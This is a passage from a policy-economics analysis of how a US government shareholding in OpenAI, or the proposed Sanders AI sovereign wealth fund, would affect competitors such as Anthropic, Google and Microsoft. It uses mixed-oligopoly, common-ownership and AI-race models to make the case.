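A ministry or bank outside the United States that uses ChatGPT may worry that American officials could read its data or cut off its access. A US government shareholding in OpenAI would add to that worry, and a government seat on the board would increase it further. Some buyers would switch to a supplier without a state owner.

But the government can already get data from any American developer, or cut off its customers, without owning shares. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, it can use a warrant or court order to make American companies hand over data they store abroad. The export letter in June 2026 shut foreign users out of two Anthropic models, though the government owned no part of Anthropic. Microsoft had no state owner either, but in 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace its office software with a German open-source package after the United States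 imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor.

A foreign buyer that left OpenAI over a 5% government stake would therefore have only slightly more reason to trust Anthropic or Google. It might instead choose Mistral in France, or a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers.

Suppose 40% of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue comes from abroad and 5% of those sales go elsewhere. OpenAI would lose $1 billion a year, more than twice what it saved on interest in the first example above. If American rivals picked up half of those sales, they would share $500 million.

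European rules could also help OpenAI's rivals. Since 2023 the European Commission has been able to block a company from winning a large public contract if foreign subsidies gave it an unfair advantage in the bidding. OpenAI would not receive a subsidy by giving shares away, but any cheap federal loans that followed might count as one.

### If the company stops maximising profit

In all these cases OpenAI still tries to maximise its profit, with some help from its new shareholder. A government with enough votes could change that goal. Economists study this as mixed oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, at least one of them wholly or partly state-owned.

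*Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (Giovanni De Fraja and Flavio Delbono, 1989) models one state company competing with several private ones. The private companies maximise profit, while the state company maximises total welfare, which is the benefit to customers plus its own and its rivals' profits. The state company increases output until the price equals the cost of producing the last unit, while a private company stops earlier to keep the price up.

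In De Fraja and Delbono's model, each extra unit costs a company more than the one before, so the state company ends up making units that its rivals could have made more cheaply. They found that with enough private rivals, the public would be better off if the state company pursued profit, because competition would already keep prices fairly low and the work would go to whoever could do it at the lowest cost.

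In *Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly* (1998), Toshihiro Matsumura modelled a company owned jointly by the state and private investors. The company puts a weight θ on total welfare and 1 − θ on its own profit, and the state can change θ by buying or selling shares. He found that, under fairly general conditions, partial state ownership is best for the public.

A two-company example shows what happens to the rival. Both companies sell the same AI service, each unit costs 40, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Call the part-state company's output x and the rival's output y. Each chooses the output that suits it best, given what the other produces:

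x = (60 − y) / (2 − θ)

y = (60 − x) / 2

Solving the two equations together gives x = 30 / (1.5 − θ). The results are:

| Weight on welfare (θ) | Part-state company's output | Rival's output | Price | Part-state company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 59.7 | 407 | 386 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
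| 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.05 the rival loses about 3% of its profit, and at 0.5 it loses 44%. Customers gain in both cases because the price falls.

The part-state company earns more after it starts giving less weight to profit because its rival expects it to produce more and cuts its own output. If the part-state company raised its output from 20 to 30 and the rival stayed at 20, the price would drop to 50 and the part-state company's profit would fall to 300. Instead, the rival cuts its output to 15, which holds the price at 55. The part-state company then sells 30 units at a margin of 15 each and earns 450.

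A company that wanted only profit could not get the same result by announcing that it would produce 30. Once the rival had cut its output to 15, the company would earn more by producing 22.5, so the rival would not believe the announcement. The public goal makes the larger output believable. The advantage disappears if the company gives that goal too much weight. At a weight of 0.75 its profit is back to 400, and at 1 it sells at cost and neither company makes a profit.

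A passive stake leaves θ at 0. The government would collect 5% of the profit, but the same managers would choose the output, and the output that maximises the whole profit also maximises the other shareholders' 95%. Both companies would still produce 20 units. The weight θ depends on votes, directors and instructions, so it need not match the size of the stake. With half the votes, the Sanders fund could raise θ well above 0.

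The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, since AI developers may not respond as the rival does here. Anthropic has agreed to pay for enormous amounts of computing whether or not it uses them, so serving another customer adds little to its costs. It might therefore cut its prices instead of its output, and both companies would then lose money.

Developers also compete on quality. If the best model wins most of the customers, an expanding OpenAI could lead its rivals to spend more on their next models. And the officials in charge might want OpenAI to win, whether or not that maximises total welfare.

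### Anthropic

Anthropic is better placed to compete with a state-backed rival than it was a year ago. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of its first day of trading, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion, according to The National. Because Anthropic can raise record sums by selling shares, a rival's cheaper loans would matter less to it.

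Anthropic's weakness is its fixed spending commitments. It must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $269 billion in total, even if its customers leave. thezvi reports that its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so it earned $11 on every $100 of sales. If it lost 5% of its sales and could not cut its costs, it would earn $6 on every $95, and its profit would fall by almost half.

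The same three suppliers could hurt Anthropic in other ways. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, so it already has the clearest reason to promote OpenAI's models over Claude, and a 5% government stake would hardly change that.

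The dispute with the Pentagon makes Anthropic the easiest rival for officials to disfavour. A government stake in OpenAI would give them another motive to keep Anthropic out of military work, because some of that work would probably go to OpenAI. The stake could also help Anthropic in court, where its lawyers could cite that motive as evidence that security was not the real reason for excluding the company.

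Anthropic could sell itself as the developer without a government owner. Its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance might appeal to foreign customers and to engineers who do not want to work for a partly state-owned company. It is hard to predict how many would switch for this reason, but most business customers probably care more about price and quality.

### Google

Google would lose the least if OpenAI could borrow more cheaply, because it can pay for much of its AI development out of its advertising profits. It also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it depends less on Nvidia than OpenAI does. If officials helped OpenAI get scarce Nvidia chips ahead of its rivals, Google could use TPUs instead.

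Google's shares in Anthropic were worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so if government favour for OpenAI cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Google would lose more than $10 billion on paper. It would also lose some of its own AI customers. But Anthropic would still owe Google the $114.5 billion for computing, and expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic, Google would gain as a shareholder and as a supplier.

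Google's biggest risk may come from antitrust law. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, in a case the Justice Department had brought. An OpenAI executive had testified earlier that year that access to Google's search results would help OpenAI build a better ChatGPT. If the government owned part of OpenAI, Justice Department lawyers would be arguing for remedies that raised the value of the government's own shares. They might have sought the same remedies anyway, but Google would have a new reason to question their motives.

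### Microsoft

Microsoft competes with OpenAI for business customers, sells it computing power and owns a large part of it. If a government stake helped OpenAI, Microsoft could therefore lose as a rival but gain as a supplier and shareholder.

If the government's 5% came from new shares, Microsoft's stake would shrink from the roughly 27% it had in October 2025 to 25.65%. At the March valuation, Microsoft would lose $11.5 billion of its $230 billion holding. Like the other owners, it would recover this loss if OpenAI's value rose by about 5.3%.

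Microsoft probably now holds less than 27% of OpenAI, because OpenAI has since issued more shares. If Microsoft bought none of the $122 billion of shares announced in early 2026, and the $852 billion valuation includes the full $122 billion, Microsoft's stake would already have fallen to about 23%. The government's shares would then reduce it to about 22%.

Neither change would matter much to Microsoft, which is worth $3.8 trillion. A loss of $11.5 billion is about 0.3% of that. Microsoft may have more at stake as a supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft can collect that money only if OpenAI stays in business, so an implicit guarantee would protect Microsoft as well as OpenAI's lenders.

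Of the three large rivals, Microsoft is the most likely to gain overall from a passive 5% government stake in OpenAI. Its own AI products would face a stronger competitor, but many of them run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft also sells access to Claude and has invested in Anthropic, so it would still have something to sell if customers moved away from OpenAI. Government control would be a bigger risk to Microsoft, since officials could tell OpenAI to cut prices or buy its computing from other companies.

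### xAI, Meta and start-ups

xAI's owner, SpaceX, has become a major supplier to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing on terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, SpaceX could therefore lose a good client as well as sales of its own models. SpaceX also launches satellites for the government, which gives Musk some influence in Washington but makes it costly for him to fall out with officials.

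A government stake in OpenAI would probably affect Meta little. Meta funds its AI with advertising revenue and uses much of it inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it depends less on contracts from other companies. It could still suffer if regulators approved OpenAI's releases faster than its own.

Start-ups that train their own models are more vulnerable because they need new money more often than Google or Anthropic does, and investors may hesitate to fund a small competitor to a company with the president's support. But many other start-ups build their products on models they rent from OpenAI, and they would benefit from a price cut like the one in the example above, from 60 to 55.

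### Favour without shares

The government can favour some companies over their rivals without owning shares in them. On 15 November 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions". Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

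The plan is part of a Commerce Department programme to sell American AI abroad in place of Chinese products. The chosen companies could get faster export licences, federal financing and help with their foreign operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Companies apply as consortia that combine chips, data tools, models, security and applications into a single package.

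The department received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the leaders, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Selection did not come with an export contract, and each sale still needs government approval. A second route was due to open on 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts the buyer wants, which should make it easier for smaller companies to join.

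Anthropic was on the reported list even though the Pentagon was still treating it as a supply-chain risk. One department was preparing to promote the company abroad while another kept it out of military work. Similarly, a stake in OpenAI would not guarantee that the whole government favoured OpenAI, particularly if the Treasury held the shares and the Pentagon chose its own suppliers.

The champions plan is also much less harmful to competition than support for a single company, because it spreads the benefits among several rivals. Its weakness is how officials choose the champions. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, warned in August that selection would depend largely on the Commerce Department's discretion, without clearly defined scoring criteria, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026). The institute also noted that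 the models had to come from majority American-owned companies.

If the government owned shares in OpenAI alone, this discretion would become more valuable to OpenAI and more worrying to its rivals. The US Department of Commerce describes the chosen packages as a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers. An official who always recommended OpenAI's package first would raise the value of the government's shares at almost no cost to the government. Anthropic would find this harder to challenge than a lost federal contract, because the buyer would be a foreign government and there might be no American award to protest.

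## What if the government held the same share of every developer?

A government that owned 5% of every frontier developer would gain nothing financially by steering a customer from Anthropic to OpenAI. If the customer is worth $100 million in profit to either company, the government's share of that profit is $5 million in both cases. Officials might still favour one company for political reasons.

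If the government held equal stakes, it would also lose less money by delaying one company's model, because its shares in the companies that gained the customers would rise enough to offset most of the loss.

But equal stakes create common ownership, in which the same investor holds shares in competing companies. Such an investor may want them to compete less, which would be bad for customers but could be good for safety.

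### How a shared owner can weaken rivalry

Suppose Anthropic cuts its prices and takes customers from OpenAI, which then has to cut its own prices to keep the rest. Anthropic's yearly profit rises by $600 million and OpenAI's falls by $1 billion. Investors who own shares only in Anthropic are better off. An investor with 5% of both companies gains $30 million on Anthropic but loses $50 million on OpenAI, so would have preferred no price cut.

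*"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) lists three assumptions behind this argument: milder competition raises the companies' profits, shareholders care about the total value of their holdings, and managers take their shareholders' interests into account. The shareholder can weaken competition without asking anyone to raise prices, by voting for less aggressive directors, accepting executive pay that barely depends on results, or never pushing managers to compete harder.

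The second assumption is doubtful for a government, because voters buy AI services too. It fits the fund OpenAI proposed, which would exist to pay dividends, better than the Sanders fund, which would not have to maximise returns.

### Evidence from airlines

Much of the argument about whether this happens in practice concerns American air fares. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) treated each route between two airports as a separate market and found that fares tended to rise when the airlines on a route came to have more large shareholders in common. The 2017 working paper, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

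The economists got a better test when the fund manager BlackRock bought a rival, Barclays Global Investors, in 2009. Combining the two portfolios increased the overlap between airlines' owners on some routes more than on others. Airline shares were a small part of the deal, so expected changes in fares are unlikely to have motivated it. Fares rose more where the overlap grew more. The economists estimated from this that common ownership raised fares by 10–12%, and that the merger alone raised the average fare by about half a percent.

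Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, reject this conclusion. The measure of common ownership combines the overlap between shareholders with each airline's share of the route, and market shares can move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. To separate the two, they repeated the analysis with placebo values for one part of the measure at a time. The link to fares disappeared when they used placebo market shares with the real owners, but it was large when they used placebo owners with the real market shares. In a summary of the paper, *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, they add that at least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters from 2001 to 2014. The link is much weaker if shareholders are assumed to have lost control of those airlines.

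Azar and his colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that one of the placebo tests was faulty, because the version meant to hold market shares constant was strongly correlated with them. Tecu says that leaving out the bankruptcies makes the original result stronger. She also describes two teams that built full models of how airlines set fares. One team found an effect and the other found none.

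*A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, which Gerardi helped to write, finds "relatively little evidence that common ownership causes lower competition" in the newest and most credible studies. Gerardi and Tecu both have a side in the dispute, but Tian (2026), in *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks*, also calls the evidence mixed. The American antitrust agencies have said they are prepared to act where the evidence is sufficient, in a statement quoted by Masulis (2025), in *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?*

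Nobody has settled whether several investors with around 5% each can raise prices. The case for concern is much stronger at 50%. Azar and colleagues call it an "obvious problem" if one owner controls half the votes in every company in an industry, and critics' doubts about small shareholders' influence would hardly apply to such an owner.

### A pricing example

The effect of a shared owner is easiest to see in the invented market from the mixed-oligopoly example, where each unit costs 40 and the price is 100 minus total output. This time each of two companies maximises its own profit plus λ times its rival's. At λ = 0 it ignores the rival, and at λ = 1 the two behave like a single company. Each produces

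60 / (3 + λ)

To find λ, let the state own a share β of both companies, and let each company have one other owner, who has no shares in the rival. Managers give each owner influence in proportion to its shares. The state wants a fraction β of both profits and has influence β. The other owner wants a fraction 1 − β of one company's profit and has influence 1 − β. Together they lead the managers to give their own company's profit a weight of β² + (1 − β)² and the rival's a weight of β², so

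λ = β² / (β² + (1 − β)²)

| State's share of both companies | λ | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 19.98 | 60.04 | 400.4 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 19.4 | 61.3 | 412 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 17.1 | 65.7 | 441 |
| 50%, non-voting | 0 | 20 | 60 | 400 |

A 5% stake barely changes the price, while a 50% stake raises it by almost a tenth. If the state has no voting rights or other influence, managers answer only to the other owner, so the price stays at 60 even with a 50% stake.

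The result for 5% depends heavily on who owns the rest. If each company has its own 95 investors with 1% each, instead of one with 95%, λ falls to 0.21 and the price to 62.6. If the state owned half of each company and 50 such investors owned the other half, λ would be 0.98 and the price would be just under the monopoly price of 70. Microsoft's ownership is closer to this scattered pattern, while founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic. O'Brien (2019) warns that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

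It also assumes that the state wants only profit from its shares. When the price rises from 60 to 65.7, customers lose about 212 and the two companies together gain only 82. If all the customers were American businesses, the Treasury would collect about 45 less tax from them and gain about 49 from the two developers through tax and its 50% stakes, leaving it only slightly ahead. A government that also cared about the customers would want lower prices.

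Some evidence for this effect also comes from airlines. Tecu cites work by José Azar and Xavier Vives, who found that fares were lower where the airlines' owners also had large holdings in other industries. Such owners gain when their other companies can fly staff cheaply, and a government has similar interests because it taxes nearly every business.

### Racing to be first

Weaker rivalry could improve safety if developers cut corners to get ahead of each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing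 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it does not care who wins.

Consider a team that knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's. Cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, that costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

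s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls when µ is large, because skill then matters more than haste.

The pricing example suggests how a shared owner might reduce enmity. A company that ignores its rival's profit has an e of 1, and one that counts half of it has an e of 0.5, so e = 1 − λ. With two teams and µ = 0.8, the results are:

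| State's share of both companies | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.997 | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 49% |

The value of µ is invented, so these percentages are not forecasts. They show that a 5% stake in both companies would hardly affect the race, while a 50% stake could make it much safer.

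The last column is higher because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. That column is probably closer to reality, since developers publish test scores and customers compare their models daily. If the state had directors on every board, they could encourage more risk-taking by passing news of one company's progress to another.

Developers also compete for reasons other than money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing about how to develop AI safely. If executives believe that a rival would handle a powerful system badly, they will want to win regardless of who owns the shares. Much of their own wealth is also in their company's stock, which gives them another reason to win. The model also treats safety only as a handicap, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and helps to sell it.

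A state with half the votes could slow the race more directly, by having its directors push for the same pause at every company. Each developer could then pause without fearing that the others would overtake it. But the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that "has the effect of coordinating" how competitors behave in the market. Developers compete partly on when they release their products, so a joint pause might well break that rule. If Congress wanted the fund to be able to push for one, it would have to write an exception for safety.

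A case about coal shows how such a dispute could arise. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal producers to cut output for the sake of the climate. The fund managers denied it, and in August 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed. A court could likewise treat a coordinated AI slowdown as a cut in output, even if its supporters saw it as a public benefit.

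### Developers outside the fund

A shared owner has less power over a market when it owns no shares in some of the competitors. Suppose the pricing example had a third company, and the state owned half of only the first two. Without state ownership, each of the three companies would produce 15 units and earn 225. With it, the two part-state companies cut their output to 12 units each, the outsider expands to 18, and the price rises from 55 to 58. The outsider's profit rises to 324, while the part-state companies' profits fall to 216 each because state ownership leads them to compete less.

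Chinese developers are the obvious competitors in which the government would hold no shares. According to the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, American developers are already cutting prices, partly to stop cheaper Chinese open models from undercutting them abroad. That competition would limit how far a common owner could raise prices. R Street also claims that the bill would tax the companies' gross receipts and leave them less to reinvest. This is wrong because the companies would pay in shares.

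Outsiders that keep prices down would also weaken any gain in safety. If the American developers slowed down and DeepSeek did not, DeepSeek would be more likely to reach a dangerous capability first, with whatever precautions it had chosen. This risk would be small if the American lead were long and the pause short. If the lead were only a few months, a common owner that wanted caution would need an agreement with China as well as half the votes in the American developers.

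Models with published weights are even harder to control through shareholdings. Once a developer has released the weights, neither the developer nor its shareholders can recall the model or stop other people from removing its safeguards. A government that bought shares afterwards could influence only the developer's later models.

### Start-ups and the $200 million threshold

No established frontier developer could stay below the Sanders bill's threshold of $200 million a year in AI receipts. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that in a little over a day. Receipts from AI services count only if the model took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The bill defines data centres, AI hardware and advanced robotics separately. A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because the bill adds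 together the receipts of companies under common control.

A start-up close to the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing. If it is worth $4 billion when it crosses, its owners would hold shares worth $2 billion, and the company would have to double in value before those shares were worth $4 billion. A company that expects to grow tenfold will cross anyway, but one that expects to grow by half would do better to turn customers away, postpone sales or license its technology to someone else.

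The tax would also discourage investment long before a company reached the threshold. An investor who sees a one-in-ten chance that a new developer will be worth $10 billion values it at about $1 billion. If the state will take half of a successful company, that value falls to about $500 million, and an investor would expect to lose money on a project that needs $700 million.

Companies already in the fund would also find it expensive to raise money by selling shares, because they would have to give the fund a free share for every new one they sold. If a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sold $10 billion of new shares and its value rose by only that amount, the free shares would push the share price down by 10%. The existing private owners' half would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, and the fund's holding would rise to $55 billion. On that basis, the $107.3 billion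 that Anthropic raised in November would have cost its existing private owners more than $50 billion. Developers would probably borrow more instead, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn.

An existing American company would find it difficult to move abroad. If it merged into a foreign company, the bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the merged company. The same would apply if its managers mostly stayed in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income did too. The bill makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the new home country. A founder who starts in London or Toronto would not trigger these rules, because there is no American company to move. The bill's definition of a covered company does not exclude foreign ones, but it is hard to see how the Treasury could make a foreign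 company such as Mistral issue half its shares.

The threshold also leaves a gap in safety, because a laboratory with no sales pays no tax, however capable its models are. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Such a company could compete to build superintelligence without the state ever owning a share.

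### Protecting the companies the state owns

A fund that owns half of every large developer and none of the small ones loses money when a start-up takes customers from the large ones. Officials could protect the fund with rules that burden start-ups more, without breaking any promise to treat the large companies equally. A testing rule that costs each developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualised revenue, but 25% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $200 million. The rule might also be good safety policy, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had chosen it for safety or to protect the fund.

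The Sanders bill partly corrects this problem, because a successful start-up would eventually give half its shares to the fund, and officials who blocked the start-up would lose those shares. If today's leading companies instead made a one-time gift of 5% of their shares, the government would have a lasting interest in protecting them, unless later entrants also had to contribute. That interest would be weaker than under the Sanders bill, because the government would lose 5 cents rather than 50 for each dollar of value the incumbents lost.

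*An End to AI Competition?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, argues that companies could use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers and customers might start to care more about a company's relationship with the White House than about the quality of its product. The article gives no data on how often this has happened, though Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf show that the worry is reasonable.

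The bill contains some safeguards against this. It lists "fair competition" among AI companies as one of the commission's five goals, bans coordinating competitors, and would require the commission to publish its votes at least every quarter. But it does not rank the five goals, and it sets no penalty for breaking the ban and assigns no agency to enforce it.

The full text also gives the fund more power than the official summary suggests. The commission must elect as many representatives to every company's board as its votes allow. These directors may pursue the commission's goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum asks how anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when all these directors have the same instructions. If the fund's directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all oppose replacing workers with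 AI, the three companies may behave alike without anybody arranging it.

The think tank overstates the law when it calls common ownership "generally illegal under federal law". Vanguard and BlackRock legally own shares in most large American companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which the think tank cites, bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. Antitrust officials have argued that it also covers an investor that sends different people to two competing boards, as the Sanders fund would. The bill bans shared directors between an AI company and any other kind of business, but has no rule on directors shared by two AI companies. Lawmakers would need to specify whether the bill or Section 8 prevails.

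### Google and Amazon's shares in Anthropic

Some common ownership already exists. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, and each owns more than $100 billion of its shares at the offer price, or about 7% of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation. If Google takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, it loses about $7 through its Anthropic shares. In the pricing example, that gives Google a λ of 0.07, about 25 times what a 5% state stake in both companies would produce if each had one other owner. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has no such reason to compete less aggressively.

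The Sanders bill might force Google and Amazon to sell their shares in Anthropic. A covered AI company could not belong to any entity with a non-AI business, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, and Google has an advertising business and Amazon a retail one. If the rule applies to minority holdings, the two would have 90 days to dispose of more than $200 billion of Anthropic shares, about twice the $107.3 billion that the company raised in November. Under that reading, the rule would also bar Microsoft from owning shares in OpenAI, and perhaps bar many pension funds from owning shares in either developer.

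Google may be able to avoid the rule. The bill would make it move its AI business into a separate company, which could apparently keep the Anthropic shares because it would have no other business. The government would then own half of each of two leading developers, one of which would still own part of the other.
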